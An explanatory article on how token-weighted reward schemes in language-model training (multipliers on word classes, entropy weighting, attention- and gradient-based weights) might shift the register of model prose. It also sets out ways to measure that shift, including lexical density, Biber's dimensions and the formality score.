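# How token-weighted rewards can shift the style and register of trained language models

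## How rewards reach single words, and what register means

A language model learns part of its behaviour from rewards. It writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Usually the score applies to the whole answer. A token-weighted reward divides the score unevenly, so some words get a larger share of the training signal than others.

Suppose a company trains a model to answer medical questions and doubles the training signal on nouns and verbs, on the theory that those words carry the facts. The new model gets more answers right, but a reader complains that its sentences are too dense and that it states flatly what the old model qualified. The weights may have caused this, but so may the rest of the training, which changes how models write even without token weights. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how a reward for a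 whole answer reaches single words, and having a way to describe prose that does not depend on one reader's impression.

### From one score to every word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. After "The drug", a model might give 20% to "reduces" and 8% to "may", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers call the distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and reward. If a model's prose has become denser after training, the model now assigns different probabilities at some of these steps.

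Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the whole finished answer counts as a single action and gets a single numerical score, the reward. A score of 0.7 might be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so training uses the advantage, which is how much better or worse than average a response scored.

One popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), finds the average by sampling several answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

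The plain policy-gradient update then looks like this:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t} A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

θ is the model's parameters, π is the policy, x is the prompt, and y_t is the token at position t. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely at that position, and A is the advantage. The update makes each token in the answer more likely in its place if the answer scored above average, and less likely if it scored below it, in proportion to the gap. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so making "reduces" more likely after "The drug" leaves less probability for "may" and all the other tokens.

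The A in the formula has no subscript t, so it is the same for every token. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the opening token, the critical reasoning step and the filler all get identical credit. A token-weighted reward makes the credit vary by token. Some schemes multiply A by a weight for each token, and others add a per-token reward to it, as *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) does. In the medical example, the designer multiplies A by 2 on nouns and verbs and by 1 elsewhere. This also doubles the downward push on nouns and verbs when the answer scored badly, so the weighting is not simply a reward for using more of them.

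Training without such weights can still treat tokens unequally. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, uses a second network to estimate the expected reward at every token, which gives each token its own advantage. Many implementations also average the loss over the length of each answer. In a worked example of Lambert's, a four-token answer and a seven-token answer have the same advantage, but each token receives a gradient of 0.25 in the short answer and 0.14 in the long one. Anyone comparing a weighted model with an "unweighted" one should know which of these methods the unweighted one used.

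### Where the score comes from

Preference training starts from judgements of which of two answers is better. In the classic version, engineers use those judgements to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then train the policy to score well on it. Lambert describes this stage as largely about the style of language, so token weights used here adjust a process that already changes style.

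Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs of answers but without a separate reward model. It widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so here too every token counts equally unless someone adds weights.

Verifiable-reward training replaces the judge with a program that checks whether the answer is right. A model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 gets a reward of 1 if the program extracts 77 from its answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it got there. For code, the program runs tests. Because this kind of reward doesn't depend on how the response is written, the prose can drift during training.

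The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) discourages training from moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty is largest where the new policy gives high probability to tokens that the reference model gave little. According to Lambert, the intuition is that the starting model has a style worth staying close to. But many reasoning runs have dropped the penalty to let the model explore, so a designer can't assume that it will be there to preserve the model's style.

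### Why anyone would weight tokens

Uniform credit gives every token in an answer the same score, so it can't separate the mistakes from the rest. If a 300-word solution contains a single arithmetic slip, the checker gives it 0, and the update makes every token in it less likely, including the 290 or so words that were fine. Over enough samples, these errors mostly cancel. The word "the", for example, appears in both right and wrong answers, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly balance. Uniform credit therefore moves the model in about the right direction on average, but the individual updates are noisy. *OPPO* (2026), a paper on token-level credit for reasoning models, says that uniform credit injects the variance of the reward at every position, whereas token-level estimates concentrate the signal on the positions that caused the result. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning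 on LLMs* (2026) calls the shared advantage a central limitation of GRPO.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raised the same complaint about preferences in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*. People judge whole texts, but models are trained token by token, and they argued that this mismatch makes learning noisier and increases the number of samples needed. They learned a reward for each token so that the combined token rewards reproduce the ranking of the whole texts. When they had example texts to train on, they used these rewards as weights to emphasise the important tokens and play down the rest.

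A January 2025 update to the paper reports follow-up work on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Token-level training scored 49.3 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, against 36.6 for training on whole-answer rewards. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the scores were 45.8 and 40.8. These gains are large, but they are based on GPT-4o's judgments and don't show whether the winning answers were denser than the losing ones.

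Finer-grained rewards are not always better, though. The same follow-up found single tokens too small a unit and instead rewarded stretches of text that are complete in meaning. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) warns that the instability of fine-grained credit may outweigh its benefits over a long training run.

Weighting by word class is a cruder version of these methods. Instead of estimating which tokens mattered for the result, the designer assumes that grammar is a good enough guide. This is attractive because software can label nouns and verbs with very little computation, and there is no extra reward model to train. But the assumption seems only partly right for medical advice. In "Do not take these together", the most important word is "not", which gets no extra weight if the designer weights only nouns and verbs.

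### Content words, style and register

Content words carry the subject matter of a text. They are nouns, adjectives, lexical verbs (main verbs, as opposed to auxiliaries) and most adverbs. Function words hold sentences together. They are articles, prepositions, pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliaries, including modals such as "may" and "should". English has about 150 function words by one count, and they make up about half of ordinary text. A weight on content words therefore applies to roughly half of everything the model writes.

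What people usually call a change in a model's "style", linguists would more often call a change in register. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, and they hold that its typical features are common because they suit that situation. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are talking to each other. "Ok, see ya later" is a normal way to end a chat but would be almost inconceivable at the end of a textbook. They use "style" for features that reflect aesthetic preference, such as the habits of a particular novelist or period.

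Research on language technology uses the term "style" more loosely. Yang and Carpuat (2025) note in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* that the field applies the term to formality and even sentiment, though formality is closer to register and sentiment is arguably content.

The distinction is useful in practice because register lets us judge dense prose by whether it fits the situation, not only by taste. Packed noun phrases suit the abstract of a clinical trial, where specialists want a lot of information in little space, but they suit a reply to a worried patient badly. The same shift in a model's language could therefore be an improvement in one product and a defect in another. One dense paragraph isn't enough to show such a shift, because Biber and Conrad look for features that are pervasive, meaning frequent across many texts of a kind.

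The reader in the medical example made two complaints, and they are separate. One is about density, and the simplest measure of it is lexical density, the share of words in a text that are content words. The other is about assertiveness, or how strongly the text commits itself to its claims. Writers lower that commitment with hedges such as "may", "perhaps" or "suggests". Consider a sentence that is dense but hedged:

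> Preliminary trial evidence suggests possible modest reductions in hospital admissions.

Nine of its ten words are content words, and it commits itself to very little. Now one that is loose but certain:

> It will keep you out of the hospital, no doubt about it.

Only three of these twelve words ("keep", "hospital" and "doubt") are content words, and there is no hedge anywhere.

Density and confidence can also rise together, which is presumably why readers treat them as one complaint. Removing the modal from "The drug may reduce admissions" gives "The drug reduces admissions", which raises the share of content words from three in five to three in four and turns a possibility into a stated fact. But while "may" is a function word, other hedges, such as "suggests" and "possible", are content words, and the dense sentence above hedges only with content words. A reward that favours content words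 would not obviously remove those hedges and might even encourage them. A rise in density is therefore poor evidence of overconfidence, and the two need separate measurements.

### What there is to go on

Few studies have directly tested whether token-weighted rewards shift register. A good test would train the same model twice on the same data, with extra weight on content words in only one run, and compare the register of the outputs. No published study seems to have done this with a modern language model. Research on token-level credit uses the most similar methods, but its goal was to improve task scores.

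The remaining evidence is indirect. Some earlier rewards favoured content words for other reasons, and the text they produced gives some indication of what such a preference can do, although the models and algorithms were different. Ordinary training probably changes style too, and that change must be subtracted before attributing a shift to the token weights. Lambert shows answers to one question from the open model Tülu 3 before and after DPO. The information is similar, but the later answer is longer and has far more structure and formatting. He also warns that preference data can favour sounding confident over being accurate or suitably uncertain. Training of this kind could cause either of the medical reader's complaints without token weights.

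A designer can use the update formula to derive, under stated assumptions, which way a given set of weights should push word choice. The derivation gives the direction of the shift but little information about its size, and the result remains a prediction until someone trains one model with the weights and one without, then compares their word counts.

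## Measure density and word-class balance

Lexical density, the share of words that are content words, is worth measuring when comparing two models because the reward favours content words and the reader complained of dense prose. But it counts nouns and verbs together, and their frequencies vary differently across registers. Reports and academic papers have many nouns and few verbs, while conversation has more verbs and fewer nouns. Higher lexical density therefore doesn't identify any one register, and a model could raise it by changing its prose in several quite different ways.

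### Lexical density

In 1971, the linguist Jean Ure proposed measuring lexical density, the share of a text's words that are content words, and found that written English typically scores above 40% and spoken English below it. A later survey by Michael Stubbs put fiction between 40% and 54% and non-fiction between 40% and 65%, so a score of 50% could belong to either. Lexical density works better for comparing texts of the same kind, such as two models' answers to the same question, than for telling genres apart.

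In 1985 Michael Halliday kept the count of content words but divided it by the number of clauses. People tend to string short clauses together when they talk and pack long noun phrases into fewer clauses when they write, so Halliday's measure can detect a difference that Ure's misses.

Both versions depend on which words the analyst counts as content words. "Heavily" is clearly one, but "very" and "then" could be classed either way, and so could "have" in "they have debts". Most reasonable rules will work, provided the analyst applies the same one to both models.

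Lexical density is also different from the type/token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. If a model writes the same sentence five times, the text has the same lexical density as a single copy but one-fifth the type/token ratio.

### Biber's dimensions

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published multidimensional analysis, a much richer way to describe a text's style. He counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar, from contractions to relative clauses. His texts came mainly from a collection of about 500 written texts in 15 genres and another of 87 spoken texts, plus some letters he added.

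Biber then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of features that rise and fall together. Texts with many contractions, for example, also tend to have many uses of "you" and few long words. Each feature has a loading on each factor, usually between −1 and 1, that measures how closely the feature follows the factor. Biber interpreted each group as a dimension and named it for what its features do for speakers and writers. Argamon (2019) explains in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* that these dimensions are continuous, so a text gets a position on a scale rather than a label.

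The most useful one here is Dimension 1, which runs from involved prose (interactive and personal) to informational prose. These are its main loadings, as they appear in the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*, a set of teaching pages on Biber's study:

| Involved end | Loading | Informational end | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private verbs ("think", "know") | .96 | Nouns | −.80 |
| Dropped "that" ("I think it failed") | .91 | Word length | −.58 |
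| Contractions | .90 | Prepositions | −.54 |
| Present-tense verbs | .86 | Type/token ratio | −.54 |
| Second-person pronouns | .86 | Adjectives before nouns | −.47 |
| First-person pronouns | .74 | | |
| "Be" as a main verb | .71 | | |
| General hedges | .58 | | |
| Possibility modals ("may", "might") | .50 | | |

Nouns have the strongest loading at the informational end of the scale and private verbs have the strongest at the involved end, so a designer who gives both the same extra weight favours features from opposite ends.

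Different kinds of verbs also mark different styles. Past-tense verbs load at .90 on Dimension 2, which separates storytelling from other prose. Suasive verbs, such as "urge" and "propose", load at .49 on Dimension 4, which measures open persuasion. A model that uses more verbs might therefore sound more conversational, more narrative or more persuasive, depending on which verbs it uses.

The table also shows that informational prose tends to have fewer hedges, even when nobody has set out to sound certain.

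To turn loadings into a score for a particular text, an analyst counts each feature per 1,000 words and compares the rate with a reference collection:

$$z_i = \frac{f_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} \qquad\qquad D = \sum_{i \in P} z_i \;-\; \sum_{j \in N} z_j$$

Here f is the text's rate for a feature, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that rate in the reference collection. P is the set of features with positive loadings on the dimension, and N is the set with negative loadings. Biber's procedure leaves out features with weak loadings and uses each remaining feature only on the dimension where it loads most strongly.

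Suppose the reference texts average 180 nouns per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 35. A model whose answers average 215 is one standard deviation above the mean. Nouns have a negative loading on Dimension 1, so this lowers the score by one point and moves the text towards the informational end.

A two-point shift on this scale is a slight change in a model's prose, even if it is statistically significant. In Biber's data, telephone and face-to-face conversations score around 35, personal letters nearly 20 and general fiction near zero. Academic prose and press reports score about −15, and official documents score lower still.

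### The formality score

Heylighen and Dewaele (2002), in *Variation in the contextuality of language*, started from a different idea. They defined the context of an expression as everything outside it that a reader needs to interpret it unambiguously. "It failed" relies heavily on context, because the reader must already know what "it" is. "The firm failed" relies on it less. Their score adds up the word classes that stand more on their own and subtracts those that lean on context. A web page on the method, *Measuring formality through word frequencies*, gives the formula:

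$$F = \frac{\text{noun} + \text{adjective} + \text{preposition} + \text{article} - \text{pronoun} - \text{verb} - \text{adverb} - \text{interjection} + 100}{2}$$

Each term is a percentage of all the words in the text. Conjunctions count toward that total but have no term of their own. The score would be 100 if every word came from the classes with a plus sign and 0 if every word came from those with a minus sign. "Formality" here means something close to explicitness, so a rude but explicit memo could score high.

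Nouns and verbs have opposite signs in this formula too, so prose can become denser while its formality score falls. Suppose a reward raises the shares of nouns and verbs by five percentage points each, with the new words replacing articles and prepositions. Lexical density rises by ten points. In the formality score, the added nouns and verbs cancel out, the lost articles and prepositions subtract ten, and after halving, the score falls by five.

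### Nominal and telegraphic prose

The same information can come in very different forms. Here are three sentences about a bankruptcy:

> A. I think that the firm failed because it borrowed heavily.
>
> B. The failure of the firm was a result of heavy borrowing.
>
> C. Heavy borrowing caused firm failure.

A sounds like someone talking. B is in nominal style, which is common in academic and official writing. It turns actions into nouns ("failed" becomes "failure") and connects them with articles and prepositions. C is in telegraphic style, which is used in headlines and hurried notes. It is dense because it drops function words.

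| | A: spoken | B: nominal | C: telegraphic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Content words | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lexical density | 50% | 45% | 100% |
| Content words per clause | 1.7 | 5 | 5 |
| Nouns | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Lexical verbs | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Articles and prepositions | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Nouns and lexical verbs as a share of words | 40% | 36% | 80% |
| Formality score | 30 | 91 | 80 |

In A's formality score, one noun and one article add 20%, while two pronouns, three verbs and an adverb subtract 60%. That leaves −40, and adding 100 and halving gives 30. In B, ten of the eleven words add to the score and only "was" subtracts (the formula counts it as a verb, although it is not a lexical verb). The sum is nine elevenths, or about 82%, so the score is 91. In C, three nouns and an adjective add 80% and the verb subtracts 20%, which leaves 60 and gives a score of 80.

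By Ure's measure, the academic-sounding B is slightly less dense than the conversational A. Halliday's measure does separate them, because A has five content words across three clauses and B has five in one. But it gives B and C the same score, and their formality scores are also fairly close. They differ most clearly in articles and prepositions, where B has five and C has none.

Now suppose a reward pays for the share of nouns and lexical verbs. C wins easily with 80%, and A comes out a little ahead of B. A designer might expect such a reward to produce academic prose, but on these numbers it favours the headline. (Multiplying the advantage on nouns and verbs, as in the medical example, doesn't pay for this share directly, so its effect needs its own derivation.)

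Each of these sentences deliberately shows only one style, but real prose mixes them. Academic writers also stack nouns, so a phrase like "firm failure" doesn't by itself make a text telegraphic. Word counts over many answers should still distinguish the two styles. A shift towards nominal style means more nouns and fewer lexical verbs, while articles and prepositions hold steady or rise. If articles and prepositions fall while nouns rise, the prose is becoming telegraphic.

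Dimension 1 alone could miss a shift towards telegraphic prose. The extra nouns push the score towards the informational end, but the missing prepositions push it back, and articles don't load on any of Biber's dimensions. Anyone checking for telegraphic prose should therefore count articles separately and report the rate for each word class next to any combined score.

### Software for counting

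Researchers usually count word classes with a tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, because thousands of model answers are too many to count by hand. Biber-style tools then apply further rules to find constructions such as a dropped "that".

Alkiek, Wegmann and colleagues (2025) released two such tools in *Neurobiber*. BiberPlus analyses the grammar of each sentence with spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, then applies hand-written rules for 96 features, including Biber's original 67 and others from later research. Neurobiber is a neural network trained to reproduce BiberPlus's output on about 32 million passages of text. It processes around 117,000 tokens per second, about 56 times as fast as an earlier open-source tagger, which is fast enough to check a model's prose throughout training.

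BiberPlus is slower than Neurobiber but better for measuring density, because it can count features. Alkiek and colleagues recommend it for tasks that need counts. Neurobiber predicts only whether a feature is present in a passage, and it was trained on 100-token passages. Almost any English passage of that length contains a noun, so the noun label would hardly ever change, even if the number of nouns rose from 15 to 35. Neurobiber suits rarer features, whose presence or absence is informative.

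The program splits long answers into spans of 512 tokens and marks a feature as present in the whole text if any span contains it. A model that merely writes longer answers will therefore seem to use more features.

Neurobiber has F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.98 when tested against labels from BiberPlus rather than from human annotators. (F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of reference labels that the program finds, and 1 is perfect.) The scores therefore measure how closely Neurobiber copies BiberPlus, including its mistakes.

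The project provides some reassurance about Biber's scheme, which is almost four decades old. Alkiek and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to Neurobiber's labels for a collection of web texts. One of the main components separated discussion forums and question-and-answer pages from technical reports and encyclopedia articles, much as Dimension 1 would. The other components matched Biber's dimensions less closely, and one mixed storytelling with opinion.

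### Comparing like with like

Averages across different kinds of text can be very misleading. Biber (2012) makes this point about English grammar in general, using conversation and academic writing as examples. An average over both includes features that don't apply to one and leaves out patterns that matter in the other.

In a test of a reward, the mix of questions can also change the average lexical density, even if the model writes exactly as before. Suppose a model's chatty answers have a lexical density of 40% and its technical answers 55%. The average is 47.5% if half the test questions are technical and 50.5% if 70% are. Using the same questions for the models being compared removes this problem, but opposite changes in two registers can still cancel out in the average.

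In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared seven open models with human writers separately in five registers: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and news. Each model received a description of the situation, such as who was talking and about what, but no passage to continue. A passage would have shown the model which register to use and made its own habits harder to see.

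The team turned each text into a list of 67 numbers, one for each of Biber's features, and standardized them against the human texts in that register. To compare the human texts X with the model texts Y, they used a distance called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x, x')} + \overline{k(y, y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x, y)}$$

The function k measures how similar two texts are, from 1 for identical feature counts down towards 0 for very different ones. Each bar denotes an average over pairs. If the model writes like the humans, a human text and a model text are on average about as similar as two texts from the same group, so the terms nearly cancel. If its style consistently differs from theirs, the average similarity between the groups drops and the distance grows.

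Two samples of human writing also differ a little by chance. Nieth and colleagues estimated the size of this difference by repeatedly drawing two separate sets of 600 texts from the same human collection. The upper end of the range was about 0.0025 in every register, and every model differed from the human texts by more than that.

The models ranked differently in different registers, which supports keeping the registers separate. In conversation, stories and how-to articles, the models used more ordinary nouns than people did, but in academic writing they used fewer, and a pooled average would blur this difference. A simple classifier trained to tell human from model texts by their feature counts was right 88% of the time with all registers mixed together and between 92% and 99% of the time within a single register.

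The natural way to adapt this method to a token-weighted reward is to replace the human texts with the unweighted model's answers and use two samples from that model to estimate chance variation. Nieth and colleagues measured distances between pairs of models in a similar way.

The distance doesn't show the direction of a shift. A shift towards nominal style and one towards telegraphic style could produce the same number, so the analyst still has to look at dimension scores and individual features. The analyst also needs to check how each program calculates the dimension scores. Nieth and colleagues describe them as sums weighted by the loadings, whereas Biber's procedure gives each feature equal weight, so scores from two programs may not be comparable.

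### Where the counts go wrong

A tagger could easily mislabel two words in sentence C, because "firm" can also be an adjective, as in "a firm refusal", and "borrowing" can also be a verb. Labeling "firm" as an adjective lowers the share of nouns and verbs from 80% to 60% but doesn't change the formality score. Labeling "borrowing" as a verb lowers the formality score from 80 to 60 but doesn't change the share of nouns and verbs. Lexical density stays at 100% in both cases.

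The tagger's mistakes may not be random, so they may not average out over thousands of answers. An article is a good clue that a noun is coming, and telegraphic prose drops articles. The tagger may therefore do worse on the weighted model's answers than on the unweighted model's, which would create a false difference or hide a real one. Checking the tags by hand for a few hundred words from each model would show whether this is happening.

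Both models' answers should also go through the same tagger. The conversations Nieth and colleagues used already had word-class labels, but the team relabelled them with spaCy because using a different tagger for one collection would have biased the comparison.

These measures are also less reliable for short texts. In a 40-word answer, changing a single pronoun to a noun raises both lexical density and the formality score by 2.5 points. The documentation for the R package *formality* quotes a warning from Heylighen and Dewaele that the score needs a few hundred words to be even minimally reliable, and that scores for single sentences are only illustrations. That applies to the scores for A, B and C above. Nieth and colleagues put the threshold for stable Biber features at about 400 tokens.

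One remedy is to join short texts of the same kind, as Yang and Carpuat did when they combined 16 sentences into each sample of formal or informal writing. This steadies the average but hides how much individual answers vary.

Argamon points out that Biber's features are local features of words and grammar and don't cover the structure of the discourse. They also miss layout, which matters because chatbots often answer in bullet points. Bullets are full of fragments without articles or verbs, so a model that switches from paragraphs to lists will look more telegraphic even if its full sentences haven't changed. Counting the features separately in lists and paragraphs avoids this.

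Finally, density depends on what counts as a word. A program that splits text at spaces finds four words in "The firm doesn't borrow", two of them content words, for a density of 50%. With "does not" written out, there are five words and the density is 40%. If a model stopped using contractions, its text would seem less dense even if the meaning stayed the same. Taggers such as spaCy avoid this by splitting "doesn't" in two.

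A language model's tokens are a poor substitute for words, because a token can be a fragment of a word. If "borrowing" is two tokens, "borrow" and "ing", sentence B has twelve tokens, six of them from content words, and its density rises from 45% to 50%. Style should therefore be measured in words, even though the reward acts on tokens.

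## Check which words the weights fall on

A designer who doubles the training signal on nouns and verbs knows which words get the extra weight, if the tagger is accurate. Most published schemes don't use word classes. They calculate the weights from the model's uncertainty, another model's attention or a reward model's gradients, so the extra weight may go to a noun, "not" or "wait". Anyone who thinks a token-weighted reward has made a model's prose denser should first check which words got the extra weight.

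### A multiplier on chosen tokens

The simplest scheme is a rule that picks out certain tokens and multiplies their reward. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, used one to correct an error in models that call software tools. For example, a user writes "Añade pan sin gluten a mi pedido" ("Add gluten-free bread to my order"), and the model picks the right function but fills in the item as "gluten-free bread" when the software needs "pan sin gluten". Only the argument value, the text that fills a slot in the function call, is wrong, so the team multiplied the reward on argument-value tokens by a factor β of 1.5 or 3 and left it unchanged on the others.

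This is fairly close to a content-word rule, because the values are mostly foods, cities, currencies and dates. But the model's output was a function call, so the experiment couldn't show any change in prose register.

Chauhan and colleagues showed that the same multiplier can help under one algorithm and do serious damage under another. With GRPO, raising β from 1 to 3 increased the share of outputs in the right language from 74.0% to 77.7%, while the share of fully correct calls barely changed (55.3% to 55.9%). With PPO, the share in the right language fell from 71.1% to 50.8%, and the share of fully correct calls fell from 45.4% to 25.9%. They attribute the collapse to the way PPO normalises advantages across a whole batch. After a collapse like that, differences between the two models' prose would mostly reflect the failed training run.

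A multiplier also changes the average weight. If nouns and verbs make up 40% of the tokens in the medical model's answers, doubling their weight raises the average from 1 to 1.4. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *CreditFilter* that Adam, the usual optimisation algorithm, cancels any constant scaling of the gradient. If nothing else in training depends on the scale (gradient clipping and a KL penalty both do), only the ratio between the weights matters, so doubling the weight on nouns and verbs is much the same as halving it on all other tokens. Dividing all the weights by 1.4 brings the average back to 1, with about 1.43 on nouns and verbs and 0.71 on everything else.

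The average weight also varies between answers. An answer with 50% nouns and verbs has an average weight of 1.5, and one with 30% has 1.3, so the first has more influence on the update. Dividing each answer's weights by their own average removes this difference.

### The model's own uncertainty

Other schemes put the weight where the model was unsure what to write next. The usual measure is entropy, which is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it:

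$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_t(v)\,\log \pi_t(v)$$

A model is almost certain to write "States" after "the United", but it could continue "The drug" in many ways. The argument for weighting tokens by entropy is that a token can only have changed the result if the model might well have written something else.

In 2025, Shenzhi Wang and colleagues introduced a blunt form of token weighting known as the 80/20 mask. It pools the tokens of a training batch, keeps the 20% with the highest entropy and gives the others a weight of zero. Zhao and colleagues object to the pooling because it keeps most of the tokens in a long, uncertain and wrong answer but can remove every token in a confident, correct one.

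Their own method, CreditFilter, ranks tokens within each answer and lets the weight fall gradually:

$$w(q) = \max\left(2^{-q/\lambda},\ \varepsilon\right)$$

Here q is the token's rank as a fraction of the answer, from near 0 for the most uncertain token to 1 for the most certain. The weight halves every time q rises by λ, which is 0.10 in correct answers and 0.14 in wrong ones. Correct answers also have a minimum weight ε of 0.1. In a correct answer of 1,000 tokens, the 100th most uncertain token gets a weight of 0.5, the 200th gets 0.25, and every token from about the 332nd onwards gets 0.1. The method also shrinks the weights in correct answers to questions the model usually gets right, and it moves back towards uniform weights when the model's entropy is very high.

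The values of λ come from measurements on the model Qwen3-8B-Base. For each position, Zhao and colleagues calculated the probability that two independent draws would give different tokens, which is

$$C_t = 1 - \sum_v \pi_t(v)^2$$

If two tokens have a probability of 50% each, C is 0.5. If one has 99% and the other 1%, C is about 0.02. When positions were ranked from most to least uncertain, C fell roughly exponentially, and λ matches the rate of that fall. The team also tried different next tokens at sampled positions and let the model finish each version, to measure how much the choice affected the chance of a correct answer. In correct answers, the most uncertain 10% of positions accounted for half the effect.

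CreditFilter scored 86.0% on the maths benchmark MATH500, averaged over three runs, compared with 78.3% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO with uniform weights. Its answers also became longer, which makes their style harder to compare.

In a single-run comparison, CreditFilter scored 87.6%, compared with 84.9% when the ranks were assigned at random and 69.4% when they were reversed, so that the tokens the model was most confident about got the most weight. Weighting tokens by word class might partly have the same effect as reversing the ranks. Long nouns often consist of several tokens, and the later ones are usually easy to predict from the first, so a multiplier on nouns puts some of its weight on tokens where the model had little choice.

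Entropy is calculated for a position, so weighting by it doesn't favour any word class by design. If "may" and "reduces" are about equally likely after "The drug", the weight goes to whichever word is sampled. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 80/20 work for the finding that gains in reasoning come from tokens where an argument can branch. The paper's own examples of reasoning tokens are "suppose", "since" and "wait", of which only "suppose" is clearly a content word.

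This could be different outside mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when entropy is high overall, many of the uncertain tokens are interchangeable wording. They offer this to explain why returning to uniform weights helps, but they didn't test it directly. If they are right, entropy weighting in open-ended writing could put much of the training signal on phrasing that has little to do with how good the answer is. A style shift would then be quite likely, but nobody could predict its direction from the weighting rule alone.

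### The attention of a judging model

In preference training, the weights can come from a model that compares the two answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this idea in AttentionPO, a method they present in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. They show the starting model a question with a preferred and a rejected answer, without revealing which is which, and have it reply "A" or "B". A language model draws on earlier tokens through attention, which assigns each of them a number when the model processes the current token. The team takes these numbers from the model's last layer at the "A" or "B" token, for every token of both answers.

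They repeat this with the answers in the opposite order and average the results. Then they scale the numbers to sum to 1 within each answer. Models tend to give the first token a lot of attention whatever it is, so they reset that token's share to the average. Finally, they multiply each share by the answer's length, which makes the average weight 1, and use the results as weights in DPO.

With the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), the ten most heavily weighted tokens in preferred answers were "(Note", "YES", "“What", "doesn", "wouldn", "False", "Yes", "No", "Explanation" and "don". For a less heavily trained version of the same model, the list was mostly words of judgement, such as "True", "Neutral" and "Positive". Neither list looks much like a sample of nouns and verbs. "Doesn", "wouldn" and "don" are the first parts of "doesn't", "wouldn't" and "don't", function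 words that directly affect what a sentence asserts. Such tokens also appear near the top of the list for rejected answers, where DPO pushes probabilities down, so we can't tell from the lists whether the method makes a model negate more or less.

The lists probably exaggerate the weight on judgement words. Huang and colleagues ranked tokens by their share of the answer's attention before multiplying by length, and a token in a short answer automatically has a large share. In an eight-token answer the average share is 0.125, about the same as the 0.124 for "True". In an answer of 357 tokens, the average length of preferred answers for the instruction-tuned model, it is 0.003. Words like "True" and "Neutral" are natural answers to classification questions, and such answers tend to be short. Ranking tokens by the weights used in training would remove this distortion.

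Another variant in the same paper may come closer to weighting content words. Huang and colleagues had the model split each answer into parts and rate each part from 1 for "filler" to 5 for "critical content". They did not report which words got high ratings, but a model following those instructions would presumably rate many function words low, although it might well give "not" a 5. The model couldn't rate single tokens reliably, so most parts were longer than one token. Only 10,111 of roughly 60,000 training examples passed a check that the parts matched the original text. This variant won 61.4% of comparisons on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, against 52.1% for AttentionPO and 54.0% for ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval, after a correction for length, AttentionPO did best with 60.8%, against 58.0% for the ratings variant and 49.0% for DPO.

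### Reward models and contrasting models

A reward model gives one score to a whole answer, but its gradients contain information about single tokens. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called DATC, which uses these gradients to estimate how the score would change if a different token stood at a given position. DATC combines these estimates with the policy's probabilities to compute a number d for each token. Making a token more likely should raise the score if d is positive and lower it if d is negative.

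The weights then depend on the advantage A as well:

$$w_t = T\,\text{softmax}_t\left(\frac{A\,d_t}{\tau}\right)$$

The softmax turns the values into positive shares that sum to 1, and multiplying them by T, the number of tokens in the answer, makes the average weight 1. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. In the main experiments, the team chose τ for each answer so that every weight lay between 0.25 and 4. The tokens with the highest d get the most reinforcement in an above-average answer, and those with the lowest d get the most suppression in a below-average one. The same noun can therefore get a high weight in one answer and a low weight in another, which isn't possible with a fixed multiplier on nouns.

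Hu and colleagues show the weights in four excerpts. In above-average answers, high weights fell on "accurately", in a passage that corrects "Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece", and on "accountable", in advice to hold leaders accountable. In below-average answers, they fell on "Google", in a guess based on too few clues, and on "water", where the answer had listed Amazon rainfall under "Tap water". All four are content words, but four chosen excerpts are weak evidence about the average. The paper uses the term "content positions" for the tokens that take part in the weighting, which include ordinary function words and most punctuation. Only a few kinds of token, such as line breaks and the end-of-answer token, keep a fixed weight of 1.

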